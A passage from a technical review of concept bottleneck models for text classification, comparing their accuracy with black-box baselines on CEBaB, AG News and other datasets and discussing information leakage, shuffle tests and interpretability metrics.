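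With MixUp, RoBERTa recovered to 72.88% on the restaurant data, 0.24 points below the baseline, and its concept accuracy returned to 96.3%. GPT-2 and BERT recovered about half to two thirds of their losses. On the film data, RoBERTa and GPT-2 passed their baselines. However, the baselines didn't use MixUp, which began as a general training method for ordinary classifiers. Some of the recovery may come from better training that would have helped the baselines too, in which case the bottleneck itself lowers RoBERTa's accuracy on the restaurant data by more than 0.24 points.

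### Correcting the concepts at test time

Tan and colleagues also measured the effect of overriding the predicted concepts. The linear layer takes continuous activations, so they had to convert each correction to a number. They set a unit to the 5th percentile of its training activations for negative, the 50th for unknown and the 95th for positive. The experiments used the enlarged restaurant data and changed up to ten concepts per review.

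Replacing more of the predicted concepts with the correct labels raised accuracy substantially. This suggests that mispredicted concepts cause a good part of the model's errors, though concepts missing from the list may also contribute. Setting concepts at random lowered accuracy. MixUp reduced the loss, and with only two concepts set at random the loss was marginal. The results for BERT and GPT-2 looked similar.

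One of their examples is a four-star review of a Las Vegas bakery that warns of long lines on weekends. The model marked both the waiting time and the waiting area as unknown and predicted five stars. Substituting ChatGPT's labels, negative for the time and positive for the area, lowered the prediction to four. A human reader then changed the waiting area back to unknown, because the review doesn't discuss it, and the prediction stayed at four. Because ChatGPT's labels can be wrong, some of the "corrections" in such an experiment replace a right concept with a wrong one.

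### Which differences exceed sampling error

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would give a different accuracy. For accuracy p on n independent texts, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The 95% margin of error is ±2.2 points for 68% accuracy on CEBaB's 1,685 test texts, and ±11.5 points for 78% accuracy on the 50 film reviews. The margins for the difference between two models tested on separate samples would be √2 times as wide, about 3.2 and 16 points.

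None of the differences on the small film set meets that standard. On the original CEBaB data, only the LSTM's gain does, and its baseline is doubtful. The drops of 3.3 to 3.7 points for the transformers trained on noisy labels also meet it, though narrowly, but the drops that remain after MixUp do not.

But the models are all tested on the same reviews, which allows a tighter, paired comparison. The difference between two models depends only on the reviews that exactly one of them gets right. If these are a share d of the n reviews, the margin is roughly 1.96 × √(d / n). GPT-2's 2.65-point drop in accuracy exceeds this margin if d is below about 30%, which seems likely for two versions of the same model. BERT's 1.48-point drop exceeds it only if d is below 10%. RoBERTa's 0.38-point drop exceeds it only if d is below 0.7%, which is implausible for two separately trained networks. Tan and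 colleagues report only average scores, so d can't be calculated.

The CEBaB margins of error are also somewhat too narrow because the test texts aren't independent. Each of the 1,755 training texts comes from a different original review, which leaves 544 originals for the development and test sets together, with about six versions of each. A model that misclassifies one version will probably misclassify some of the others. If the correlation between errors on versions of the same review is 0.1, the 2.2-point margin grows to about 2.7 points.

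Random variation between training runs adds further noise. In the notes to their code for *CBM NLP*, Tan, Cheng and colleagues warn that fixing the random seed doesn't fully control how the network starts out, and they advise running the program several times "to get good scores". The paper averages its runs, which is sound, but keeping only the best run would inflate the result. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of six will be about 1.3 points above the average. The scoring of the film reviews must also have differed from the description, because the average of six accuracies on 50 reviews has to be a multiple of a third of a point, and BERT's 80.5% is not.

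Without MixUp, the bottleneck lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons, which covered the three transformers on the original and enlarged versions of both datasets. This consistency is more persuasive than any single difference. The comparisons share test texts, so they aren't independent, but this pattern would be unlikely if the bottleneck had no effect on accuracy. For a transformer with clean labels on CEBaB, a loss of between zero and three points fits the evidence.

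### Later results on CEBaB

Sun, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with RoBERTa. Their plain classifier scored 68.2% on CEBaB, and the bottleneck version scored 66.9%, 1.3 points lower. SparseCBM, the pruned design by Tan and colleagues, scored 64.4%. The plain classifier's score is about three points below the 71.36% that Tan and colleagues obtained with the same underlying model, so the training set-up affects accuracy more here than the bottleneck does.

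The study also used two other review datasets with human concept labels. On beer reviews, the bottleneck model scored 88.3% and the baseline 88.2%. On hotel reviews, the scores were 97.9% and 98.1%. The two models scored nearly the same on both datasets, although the high baseline on hotel reviews leaves little room for a difference to show.

ECO-Concept, which learns 20 concepts without concept labels, has the highest CEBaB score in its developers' comparison, 69.7%. This is 1.5 points above their baseline, a difference within the sampling margin. Its concepts are also less clear than CEBaB's four, since a language model could identify a meaning for only 60% of them.

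In the 2023 and 2025 comparisons, plain transformers and those with a standard bottleneck both scored between 64% and 71% on CEBaB when trained without extra reviews. GPT-4, though larger, got 51.3% right when Tan and colleagues prompted it for the ratings in 2023 without fine-tuning, probably because the line between three and four stars depends on the habits of these raters. GPT-4 is long out of date, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

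More training data has improved accuracy more than any design change so far. In the CEBaB paper, training on the larger set of 11,728 texts, which includes all the rewrites, raised RoBERTa's macro F1 from 0.70 to 0.75 and the LSTM's from 0.60 to 0.68. Tan and colleagues trained their bottleneck models only on the smaller set, and the theory predicts that a bottleneck would reduce accuracy more on the larger one.

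## Classifiers with machine-written concepts

Tan and colleagues used at most ten concepts and a few thousand reviews, partly because human labels are scarce. If machines write the concepts and label the texts, researchers can use benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of examples. CB-LLM, a design of this kind by Sun and colleagues, comes within 0.6 points of fine-tuned RoBERTa on four datasets. But one of its training steps uses the correct answers to edit the concept labels, which makes its accuracy weaker evidence for named concepts.

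### From a list of phrases to a prediction

Two of the datasets, SST2 (sentences from film reviews) and Yelp Polarity (reviews of businesses), have a positive and a negative class. AG News has four topics, and DBpedia sorts encyclopaedia entries into 14 types. CB-LLM handles all of them in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class in turn, such as "Good breakfast options" for positive Yelp reviews. The lists add up to 208 concepts for SST2, 248 for Yelp, 216 for AG News and 476 for DBpedia.
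2. An embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector that reflects its meaning, scores every text against every concept. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, so it is higher when the meanings are closer.
3. A correction rule edits the scores with the help of the class labels.
4. The language model and a new bottleneck layer, with one unit per concept, learn to reproduce the edited scores.
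5. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the units' positive activations. A penalty pushes most of its weights to zero, so that only some of the concepts count towards each class.

Using an embedding model in step 2 avoids asking a language model about each text and concept separately, which would take about 267 million calls for DBpedia's 560,000 training texts.

Step 3 sets a concept's score to zero unless the score is positive and ChatGPT wrote the concept for the text's true class. The table shows accuracy with and without this step.

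| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, baseline | 94.62 | 97.78 | 95.08 | 99.17 |
| RoBERTa, uncorrected concepts | 90.12 | 93.12 | 90.09 | 98.31 |
| RoBERTa, corrected concepts | 94.07 | 98.06 | 94.53 | 99.28 |
| GPT-2, baseline | 91.54 | 97.62 | 94.46 | 99.11 |
| GPT-2, uncorrected concepts | 88.69 | 93.47 | 89.46 | 98.30 |
| GPT-2, corrected concepts | 90.72 | 97.26 | 92.61 | 99.18 |
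| Gemma-2-2B, baseline | 96.10 | 96.29 | 95.38 | 99.27 |
| Gemma-2-2B, corrected concepts | 95.94 | 98.60 | 94.71 | 99.33 |

Without the correction, RoBERTa loses 4.5 to 5 points on three datasets and 0.9 on DBpedia. With it, the concept model recovers nearly all of this loss and scores slightly above the baseline on Yelp and DBpedia. GPT-2 recovers less on AG News, where it stays 1.85 points below its baseline.

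The largest gain in the table, 2.3 points for Gemma on Yelp, probably comes from a poorly trained baseline. Gemma is newer than GPT-2, yet its baseline scores 96.3%, below GPT-2's 97.6%.

Some of the smaller differences could be chance. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, trained plain RoBERTa on AG News five times, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If the concept model's accuracy varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points. The corrected model's accuracy drop of 0.55 points on AG News is less than two of these standard deviations, while the uncorrected model's drop of 4.99 points is far more.

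### Class labels inside the concept targets

Suppose an AG News story about a football club's share price is filed under Business, and the embedding model gives it invented scores of 0.42 for "company earnings" and 0.38 for "sports events and achievements". The correction keeps the 0.42 and sets the 0.38 to zero, because ChatGPT wrote the second concept for the Sports class. The sports unit therefore learns to stay inactive on a story that involves sport. Its training target is closer to "sports events in a story filed under Sports" than to the concept it is named after.

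The corrected targets also reveal the class label. Only concepts from a text's true class can score above zero, so adding up the scores by class identifies the label of every training text that still has a positive score. In the theory's terms, these targets are complete by construction. They would still reveal the class if ChatGPT's phrases were replaced with unrelated ones assigned to classes at random, as long as some scores were positive.

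A network that learns to reproduce the corrected scores is learning the classification task under concept names, so matching the baseline is little evidence that the named concepts are sufficient for the task. The comparison is still fair in the usual sense, because CB-LLM never receives the labels of the test texts and the baseline also trains on class labels.

Part of the 4.5 to 5 points lost without the correction may be due to the embedding model, so that figure isn't a clean estimate of the accuracy lost by using named concepts either. The embedding comes from a general-purpose model that was never trained on the task. Each uncorrected score is a linear function of this embedding, so a linear layer that received the exact scores could do no better than the best linear layer on the embedding itself.

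The correction also fixes mistakes. A sentence complaining that a film offers little to laugh at may score high on "Clever and unexpected humor", because both are about humour. The correction rightly sets this score to zero, since the sentence is negative and the concept belongs to the positive class. But if a negative Yelp review praises the lobster and complains about the bill, the same rule wrongly erases "Amazing flavors". Accuracy figures can't separate the benefit of better labels from that of extra class supervision, though tests that shuffle the concept labels can help.

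Ranjbar and colleagues' comparison on AG News also suggests that these concepts follow the classes closely. They measured concept-label purity, which reflects how strongly each concept is tied to a single class. CB-LLM scored 0.82, and the other designs scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Some of that gap would exist without the correction, since ChatGPT wrote the concepts class by class.

### Human ratings of the corrected model

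The main evidence that CB-LLM's units mean what their names suggest comes from crowdworkers. In a study by Sun and colleagues, they rated how well concepts matched their top texts on a scale of 1 to 5. The corrected model averaged 4.12 and a rival design with concept labels from a language model averaged 2.75, though the two tied at 3.47 on SST2. When the workers compared explanations directly, they preferred CB-LLM's about half the time and the rival's less than a third of the time.

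These ratings don't settle the question about the correction, because the uncorrected model wasn't in the comparison. The rival was also easy to beat. It scored between 2.1 and 2.8 on three datasets, while random pairings averaged about 3.1 in other rounds of rating. The workers also saw only the texts with the highest activations, which mostly come from the concept's own class, where the correction doesn't change positive scores. The share-price story, where the correction does harm, would be unlikely to appear in the list for "sports events".

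Some of the top texts fit their concepts only loosely. Those for "Clever and unexpected humor" include a complaint about crude slapstick, and those for "Great chemistry between actors" include praise for a single performer. But the texts for "Good breakfast options" are all about good breakfasts.

Switching off one unit gives better evidence that the names fit the units. Removing "Overpriced" changed the prediction for 2,726 Yelp test reviews from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of them clearly called the place overpriced. (The figure would be more informative alongside the share among negative reviews whose prediction didn't change.) One of the reviews praised the lobster tails and complained about the price. With "Overpriced" removed, "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" dominated its prediction. These two units, both named for praise, were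 active on a review that the model had classed as negative, so training had not turned them into pure class detectors.

### Labels from a language model

Similarity is a crude test of whether a concept applies to a text, and the obvious alternative is to ask a language model. In Text Bottleneck Models (Ludan et al., 2023), GPT-4 writes new concepts after looking at texts that the current classifier gets wrong. GPT-4 then scores every text on every concept, and a linear layer uses the scores to predict the class. No bottleneck layer is trained, so the task labels can't change the concept scores. Each new text requires a set of GPT-4 calls, and the original experiments used only about 250 texts per dataset.

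Sun and colleagues compared CB-LLM with a cheaper stand-in for this method and for Tan and colleagues' use of ChatGPT labels. The stand-in used Llama-3-8B to label 1,000 texts per dataset, which still took up to 8.8 hours. With RoBERTa, it lost 1.9 points of accuracy on SST2, 2.4 on Yelp, 5.4 on AG News and 0.7 on DBpedia. It was therefore more accurate than uncorrected CB-LLM on three of the four datasets, although Sun and colleagues describe their uncorrected model as significantly better. With GPT-2, the uncorrected model was more accurate on all four, and the stand-in lost 16.4 points on SST2.

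The comparison confounds the quality of the labels with their number, because CB-LLM had concept scores for all the training texts, up to 560,000, and the stand-in had labels for 1,000. The results are also weak evidence about the original method, since GPT-4 is a much stronger labeller than Llama-3-8B.

### Choosing a small set of concepts

A reader can't easily check an explanation that draws on 216 concepts. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) tried to find the smallest set of concepts that keeps the classifier's accuracy. Their method, CT-CBM, starts by freezing a fine-tuned classifier.

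A mid-sized language model, Gemma-2-9B, first lists the topics of each text. The method then groups similar topics, so that "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" end up under "supernatural entities". It scores each candidate concept by multiplying how much the concept matters to the classifier's decisions by how easily a simple linear rule can detect it in the classifier's internal vectors. The first version of the bottleneck contains enough high-scoring concepts to cover 99% of the training texts.

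CT-CBM decides whether to add more concepts by training the model with and without a side channel, a set of unnamed units that also feeds the prediction. It adds concepts until the version without the side channel reaches 95% of the other version's performance, then discards the side channel. This test of completeness is practical but loose. If the version with the side channel is 90% accurate, the version without it can be 4.5 points worse, and the version with the side channel may itself be worse than the original classifier.

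In the main comparison, CT-CBM chose from the same language-model-labelled concepts that Tan and colleagues' design used in full. These are the accuracies with BERT, with the number of concepts in brackets:

| Dataset | Baseline | Tan and colleagues' design | CB-LLM | CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0 | 90.1 (41) | 90.0 (41) | 90.6 (12) |
| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.5 (63) | 99.3 (63) | 99.5 (18) |
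| Ledgar (contract clauses) | 95.6 | 97.0 (78) | 95.1 (78) | 96.1 (13) |
| Medical Abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 (57) | 57.9 (57) | 56.7 (15) |
| Movie Genre | 91.7 | 91.6 (68) | 91.4 (68) | 92.7 (14) |

No design loses more than a point outside Medical Abstracts, and CT-CBM does this with 12 to 18 concepts. On Medical Abstracts, all three lose about five or six points. The larger concept sets do hardly any better there, which suggests that the machine-written concepts leave out something the baseline uses. CT-CBM loses 2.6 points on that dataset with DeBERTa, a stronger model.

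Small training sets may make the concept models compare better with the baseline than they would with more data, as the theory predicts. The classifiers were trained on about 4,000 AG News stories, which helps explain why the baseline scores 91% here and 95% in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

The Gemma-2-2B results have the same kind of problem as Sun and colleagues' Yelp comparison. In Bhan and colleagues' appendix, the Gemma baseline gets 85.7% on AG News and the bottleneck version gets 91.1%. BERT, a much smaller and older model, gets 91.0% without any concepts, so the apparent gain of 5.4 points is more likely due to a fault in the baseline than to the bottleneck.

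The appendix also reports a control that replaced the importance scores with random numbers. Over ten runs, the models averaged 90.5% on AG News, against 90.6% for the full method, and both scored 99.5% on DBpedia. On Movie Genre, the random choice lowered accuracy by one point. The other selection rules stayed in place, so the concepts weren't entirely arbitrary, but which dozen the model gets seems to matter little for accuracy.

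### A vector for each concept

An ordinary bottleneck gives a concept the same weight in every text. Someone reviewing a drug might mention side effects but add that most other medications cause them too. A fixed negative weight on "side effects" counts that remark against the drug as heavily as a serious complaint.

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, let the weights change with the text. Their model, LICEM, computes a vector for each concept as well as a value, and a small network turns the vector into that concept's weights for the text at hand:

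score for class i = sum over concepts j of (weight of j for class i in this text × value of j) + bias for class i in this text.

The explanation still lists how much each concept contributed. In one version, the language model sets each concept's value by answering yes or no to whether the concept is present, so nobody has to label anything.

The results below compare that version with an ordinary linear bottleneck on the same yes-or-no answers. The baseline is a small network on top of a frozen language model, Mixtral 8x7B.

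| Dataset (classes) | Baseline | Linear bottleneck | LICEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (3) | 88.8 | 82.7 | 89.6 |
| IMDb film reviews (2) | 86.9 | 85.0 | 88.4 |
| CLINC-OOS, user requests (151) | 85.1 | 12.4 | 76.9 |
| Banking-77, customer queries (77) | 91.8 | 7.9 | 89.3 |

The linear bottleneck fails on the last two datasets because of the concept values, not because the linear layer is too simple. On CLINC-OOS, a decision tree using the same yes-or-no answers reached 12.5%, and a small neural network reached 12.3%. The answers don't distinguish the 151 kinds of request. This is the ceiling from the theory, and it is visible here because the answers are fixed, so training can't encode extra information in them.

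The same reasoning applies to CEBaB, where all three classifiers score between 82.7% and 84%, about five to six points below the baseline. That drop is larger than the one Tan and colleagues found with jointly trained units, although they predicted five ratings rather than three classes. Yes-or-no answers are also coarser than CEBaB's own labels. For the concept "good food", "no" can mean either that the review calls the food bad or that it doesn't mention the food.

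LICEM avoids the ceiling because its weights carry information from the text that the concept values lack. If at least one concept has the value 1, the network could in principle set that concept's weights to the scores a black-box classifier would give, and so copy its predictions exactly. De Santis and colleagues discourage this by penalising large weights and biases. They also changed the concept values directly and found that LICEM's predictions responded about as strongly as those of an earlier design with concept vectors, or more strongly. But a reader can see only that side effects counted for little in a review, not why, because the weight comes from an unnamed vector.

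Whether LICEM gains or loses accuracy on IMDb also depends on the baseline. It scores 1.5 points above the frozen model with a trained head, but 6.6 points below the same Mixtral model prompted directly for the answer, which reaches 95.1%.

### Concepts found inside the network

Two designs from 2026 instead find the concepts first and name them afterwards. *AnyBottle* takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. A "teacher" classifier on the same frozen model guides the selection. In each round, the method finds the texts where the current bottleneck differs most from the teacher, then looks for words that the teacher relies on and the bottleneck misses. It adds whichever feature active on those words best explains the remaining error.

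On AG News, this gave 90.4% with about 94 concepts, 0.2 points below the teacher. A linear classifier on all 31,477 active features did no better. On PubMed-20k, where the task is to say which part of a medical abstract a sentence belongs to, 100 concepts gave 76.0% and matched the teacher, while the full set of features gave 73.6%. (The scores are balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally.)

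The teacher is a small network on a frozen Gemma model, so the 0.2 points don't measure the accuracy cost against a fine-tuned baseline. Fine-tuned RoBERTa gets about 95% on AG News. Part of the difference from 90.4% may come from the underlying models, but the comparison shows that a frozen teacher can be a weak baseline.

The method's accuracy depends on the choice of teacher. A second type of teacher, an instruction-following model with no training on the task, got only about 70% on AG News, and the bottleneck reached 70.5% with 30 concepts. A linear classifier on all the teacher's active features got 88.3%, so the selection process missed useful information in those features.

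The concepts' names are less reliable than the classifiers' accuracy. In a test of the names, one language model described each concept and another used the description to predict how strongly new texts would activate it. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.47 for the first teacher on AG News and 0.09 for the second, whose descriptions were therefore nearly useless for predicting activations.

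Ranjbar and colleagues attach small modules to several layers of a transformer. Each module turns the layer's vectors into concept units, and gates control which units are active for each word. The prediction uses only these units. Training rewards accuracy and units that are selective and don't duplicate one another. Language models name the units afterwards.

The performance loss varies considerably by task. On AG News, it is 0.4 points, from 94.8% to 94.4%. On toxic comments, F1 for the main label falls from 71.6 to 70.8. On GoEmotions, where a text can have any of 28 emotion labels, macro F1 falls from 52.3 to 45.9, with the largest losses on rare emotions. Using a frozen RoBERTa model already fine-tuned on the task reduces the GoEmotions loss to 1.4 points.

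The 6.4-point loss comes from forcing the prediction through the modules, not from making the units more concept-like. When Ranjbar and colleagues kept the same modules but dropped the training terms that encourage selective, distinct units, macro F1 was 45.1, slightly lower than with those terms. Koh and colleagues found the opposite for birds, where narrowing the layer barely reduced accuracy and concept supervision caused most of the loss. But Ranjbar and colleagues' units don't have to match any concept labels, so the extra training terms restrict them far less than concept supervision would.

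### Cost against the number and source of concepts

Most of these experiments use AG News, so their accuracy losses on it can be compared. Each loss is measured against the design's own baseline, because the baselines range from 90.5% to 95.1%.

| Design | Concepts | How class labels affect the concept values | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM, uncorrected | 216 | Not at all | 4.99 |
| CB-LLM, corrected | 216 | Through the correction rule | 0.55 |
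| Tan and colleagues' design, as run by Bhan and colleagues | 41 | Through joint training | 0.9 |
| CT-CBM | 12 | Through joint training | 0.4 |
| *AnyBottle*, first teacher | 94 | Through the teacher | 0.2 |

Adding concepts doesn't reduce the accuracy loss. Bhan and colleagues' experiments show this most clearly because the underlying model stays the same. BERT got 91.1% on AG News with either 12 or 100 of their own machine-written concepts. When they pooled two sets of concepts, BERT got 90.3% with all 141 and 91.1% with a selection of 12.

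The number of classes explains part of this. A classifier with four classes compares four scores, and its choice depends only on three independent differences between them. Three continuous units could in principle carry everything the baseline uses to choose a topic, if training were free to put it there. Two classes need only one such unit, and DBpedia's 14 need 13. The 12 concepts used for AG News, or the 18 for DBpedia, are few enough for a person to read but enough to carry all the information that determines the choice. These datasets are therefore poorly suited to finding a minimum number of concepts.

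Tasks with more possible answers are harder. Even LICEM loses 8 points on CLINC-OOS, which has 151 classes. In a related test, Ranjbar and colleagues had a Qwen language model choose a missing verb from its entire vocabulary. Routing the prediction through concept units lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 50.8%. The whole loss came from ordinary verbs, where accuracy dropped from 43.4% to 38.8%. The concept version was slightly more accurate on auxiliaries such as "is" and "have".

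The source of the concept values appears to matter more than their number. In the AG News table, the accuracy loss is under a point for every design that uses the class labels to help shape the values, and about five points for the one that doesn't. With GPT-2 in place of RoBERTa, CB-LLM loses 1.85 points with the correction and 5 without it. On CEBaB, De Santis and colleagues' fixed yes-or-no answers, which also don't depend on the task labels, lower accuracy by about five to six points.

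Bhan and colleagues' results suggest that the accuracy of the concept labels matters less. They trained CT-CBM on AG News with two sets of machine labels. A language model made the first set by checking each text against each concept, and the units predicted those labels with an F1 of 74.5. The second set came from the topic lists, and the F1 was 52.1. Task accuracy was 90.6% with the first set and 91.1% with the second. On Movie Genre, the F1 fell from 84.5 to 50.4, but accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 92.6%. The second set of labels may be noisier, which would lower the F1 even for units that detect their concepts well. But if the predictions depended mainly on whether the named concepts were present, such a large drop in concept detection should have lowered accuracy by more than a tenth of a point.

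## Tests of whether concept models rely on their concepts

Bhan and colleagues' AG News classifier stayed just as accurate when they used concept labels that its units predicted much less well. Leakage could explain this result. With enough leakage, a concept model is a black-box model, even though its units are labeled with concepts.

### How a "food" unit can carry the rating

Suppose a restaurant-review model sets its food unit to 0.95 for five-star reviews and to 0.85 for four-star reviews. Both values are close to 1, so both count as "positive" and agree with the human label, and a reader who checks the explanation sees good food in both cases. But the linear layer receives the exact number. If it computes the evidence for five stars over four as 40 × (food − 0.9), it gets +2 for the five-star reviews and −2 for the four-star reviews, which gives the right rating a probability of 88%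 each time.

Joint training encourages this. If the two ratings are equally common and nothing else in the bottleneck tells them apart, a unit that outputs 0.95 for all these reviews gives a label loss of 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. Outputting a different value for each rating lowers the label loss to 0.13 and raises the average concept loss only from 0.05 to 0.11. With a concept weight γ of 0.5, the value that worked best for Tan and colleagues, the total loss falls from 0.72 to 0.18.

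CEBaB's four units have ample capacity for this, since four continuous values can in principle determine a choice among five ratings. They could even encode the effect of a complaint about the bill.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) separates two forms of leakage. In task leakage, a unit carries more information about the label than the true concept does, as in the example above. In inter-concept leakage, a unit carries more information about another concept than its own true concept does. For example, the food unit might drop whenever a waiter was rude, by more than the real correlation between bad food and bad service would explain.

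The obvious remedy is a hard bottleneck, which turns each unit into a 0 or a 1 before the linear layer uses it, so that 0.95 and 0.85 both normally become 1. A soft bottleneck passes on the continuous value. But a hard bottleneck also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as a 0.5 for a review that is hard to read. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports that in image experiments, accuracy was only slightly lower with hard units than with soft ones. It fell from 67.5% to 67.3% on bird species, and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object.

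### Accuracy above the ceiling

If a model that uses only concepts beats the best accuracy possible from the true concepts, the surplus must come from somewhere else. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this as their measure:

leakage = max(model accuracy − best accuracy from true concepts, 0).

The second term is the ceiling from the theory. Their clearest case uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing and accessories in ten equally common classes. The concepts are broad categories, and the final prediction depends on six mutually exclusive ones. One is "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. If a classifier's only information is that an item is a top, it can do no better than always pick the same one of those three classes. With six groups, it can get at most six of the ten classes right, so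 the ceiling is 60%.

A standard soft bottleneck scored 91.19%, so its leakage is 31.19 points. Subtracting its score from the black-box baseline's 92.68%, the usual method, gives an accuracy loss of 1.49 points, but a model that used only the meanings of these concepts would lose at least 32.68 points.

As Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced more of the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model's accuracy fell to the 60% ceiling, because each correction overwrote the extra information leaking through the unit's value. Two hard designs stayed below the ceiling, at 52.3% and 57.7%. They lost more than 30 points relative to the soft bottleneck, whereas hard units in Park's experiments lost about a point or less. The gap was probably smaller there because Park's models had 112 or more concepts, which left much less missing information for soft units to add.

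Kalampalikis and colleagues also built a version with soft units in which each class can use only the concepts that a person has linked to it. It scored about 57%, with no measurable leakage. Restricting only how the concepts influence one another left 30 points of leakage, or about 8 if the values of mutually exclusive concepts also had to sum to 1.

A model can score zero on this measure and still leak. If the concepts are complete, the ceiling is 100% and no model can exceed it, however much its units leak. Koh and colleagues' bird attributes are complete in this sense because they identify the species. If the ceiling is lower, a leaking model can still fall below it because it predicts some concepts wrongly.

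### Retraining on shuffled concepts

Park's test works even when the concepts are complete. It shuffles the concept labels across the training images by giving each image another image's whole list, so a picture of a truck may get the labels of a rose. This keeps each concept as common as before and preserves the correlations between concepts, but the lists no longer relate to the images or their classes. Park then retrains the model with the same settings and measures how well it predicts the class. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should fall to chance accuracy, which is 1% on CIFAR-100.

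The models in this test used a frozen image encoder and 892 concepts.

| Model | Accuracy, real concept labels | Accuracy, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Latent class model (hard) | 65.5 | 1.0 |
| Hard bottleneck | 62.0 | 1.0 |
| Stochastic bottleneck (hard) | 64.3 | 5.0 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 64.8 | 65.3 |

Like CB-LLM, the label-free bottleneck uses similarity scores as concept labels, but for images. It gets the scores from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, and trains a linear layer to reproduce them. It was as accurate with shuffled labels as with real ones. A unit trained on shuffled labels can learn little except the concept's average score, but its output still varies slightly from image to image. The method then rescales each unit's output to a standard spread, which probably makes even tiny variations usable.

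The test is somewhat unfair to the method because Park turned off a filter that is normally part of it. The label-free bottleneck usually drops concepts that its units fail to reproduce, which would have removed every shuffled concept. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would accept meaningless concepts in practice, but its 64.8% accuracy is still no evidence for the concepts, because the model is just as accurate when they are shuffled. To support a claim that a bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy, researchers also need to show that accuracy falls to near chance after shuffling.

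Park also corrected the concepts of models trained on real labels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 143 concepts, 50 corrections lowered the label-free model from 86.7% to 77.8% and raised the hard bottleneck from 86.8% to 89.3%. ("Correct" here means agreement with CLIP, which supplied the labels, and CLIP makes mistakes.)

The latent class model passes the shuffle test without being less accurate than other concept models. It sorts images into typical combinations of concepts, such as black wings with a black body, so evidence for one concept raises the probability of others that usually accompany it. This recovers some of the accuracy that a plain hard bottleneck loses. But Park compares concept models only with one another, so the experiment doesn't show how their accuracy compares with that of a black-box baseline.

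### Random strings and Roman law

Another test replaces a bottleneck's concepts with irrelevant ones. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They compared concepts that GPT-3 had written for the classes, terms from a Wikipedia article on Roman law, and random strings such as "hboxpfschan". Linear bottlenecks scored above 85% with both the Roman law terms and the random strings.

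A linear concept layer multiplies the image's vector v by a matrix A, and the linear classifier multiplies the result by another matrix B. The output is B(Av), which equals (BA)v, so the two layers together are one linear classifier on the original vector. If there are enough concepts, the two layers can represent any linear classifier on v, whatever the concepts mean. For example, if v has two entries, x and y, two arbitrary concepts might have the scores x + 2y and 3x − y. Adding twice the second score to the first gives 7x, and subtracting the second from three times the first gives 7y, so the classifier can recover the whole vector.

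When there are fewer concepts than entries in the vector, some of the vector's information is lost. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) therefore describes leakage as growing when the number of concepts approaches the length of the vector. A classifier may then recognise cats partly by "doors" or "body paint". The paper's remedy is a decision tree that uses only a few concepts at each branch. Park's shuffle test used 892 concepts, more than the 512 or 768 entries of common CLIP vectors, which helps explain why the label-free model lost no accuracy.

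Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the concept layer so that the two matrices no longer merge. On ImageNet100, switching such a model from relevant concepts to random strings lowered its accuracy by about 25 points, from 85.5% to roughly 60%. They conclude that the non-linear step forces predictions to pass through the concepts, but the model's accuracy with random strings was still far above the 1% expected by chance.

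Part of the explanation is that random strings are a weaker control than shuffled labels. A vision-language model's similarity score between a photograph and "hboxpfschan" has no useful meaning, but it still depends on the photograph. A network that reproduces 2,500 such scores therefore passes on a lot of information about the image. Shuffling the labels removes any connection between an image and its concept labels.

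The non-linear bottleneck is also less accurate than a linear classifier on the same image vectors, scoring 82.3% compared with 91.3%. Training the bottleneck to match the linear classifier's scores as well as the correct labels raised its accuracy to 85.5% and narrowed the gap from 9.0 points to 5.8. On Places365, a set of photographs of scenes, the same method narrowed the gap from 13.7 points to 11.9. Tapli and colleagues caution that the improved models need checking for leakage, since the linear classifier's scores could also lead the units to carry information about the class.

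### Checking which concepts are active

The tests so far treat the concepts as a block. One can also look at single predictions and check whether the concepts behind them are really there. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, do this with bird and scene photographs for which people have labelled the attributes of each image. They combine three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy).

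Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive for an image, and precision is the share of active concepts that people also marked as present. The score is the harmonic mean of sparsity, precision and accuracy, so one very low value makes the score low. A model with 0.97 sparsity, 0.54 precision and 0.77 accuracy gets 0.72. If its precision were 0.05, it would get about 0.13.

Panousis and Marcos use "flexibility" to mean a model's ability to gain accuracy by using concepts that don't match the image. In one experiment, they showed the trade-off within a single design by training a standard concept model on the bird attributes, switching off every concept whose score fell below a threshold, and retraining the classifier on the rest.

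| Threshold | Accuracy | Inactive concepts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 81.1% | 4.4% | 10.6% |
| 0.1 | 79.3% | 75.8% | 35.2% |
| 0.5 | 61.7% | 93.6% | 65.3% |
| 0.9 | 15.4% | 99.2% | 87.8% |

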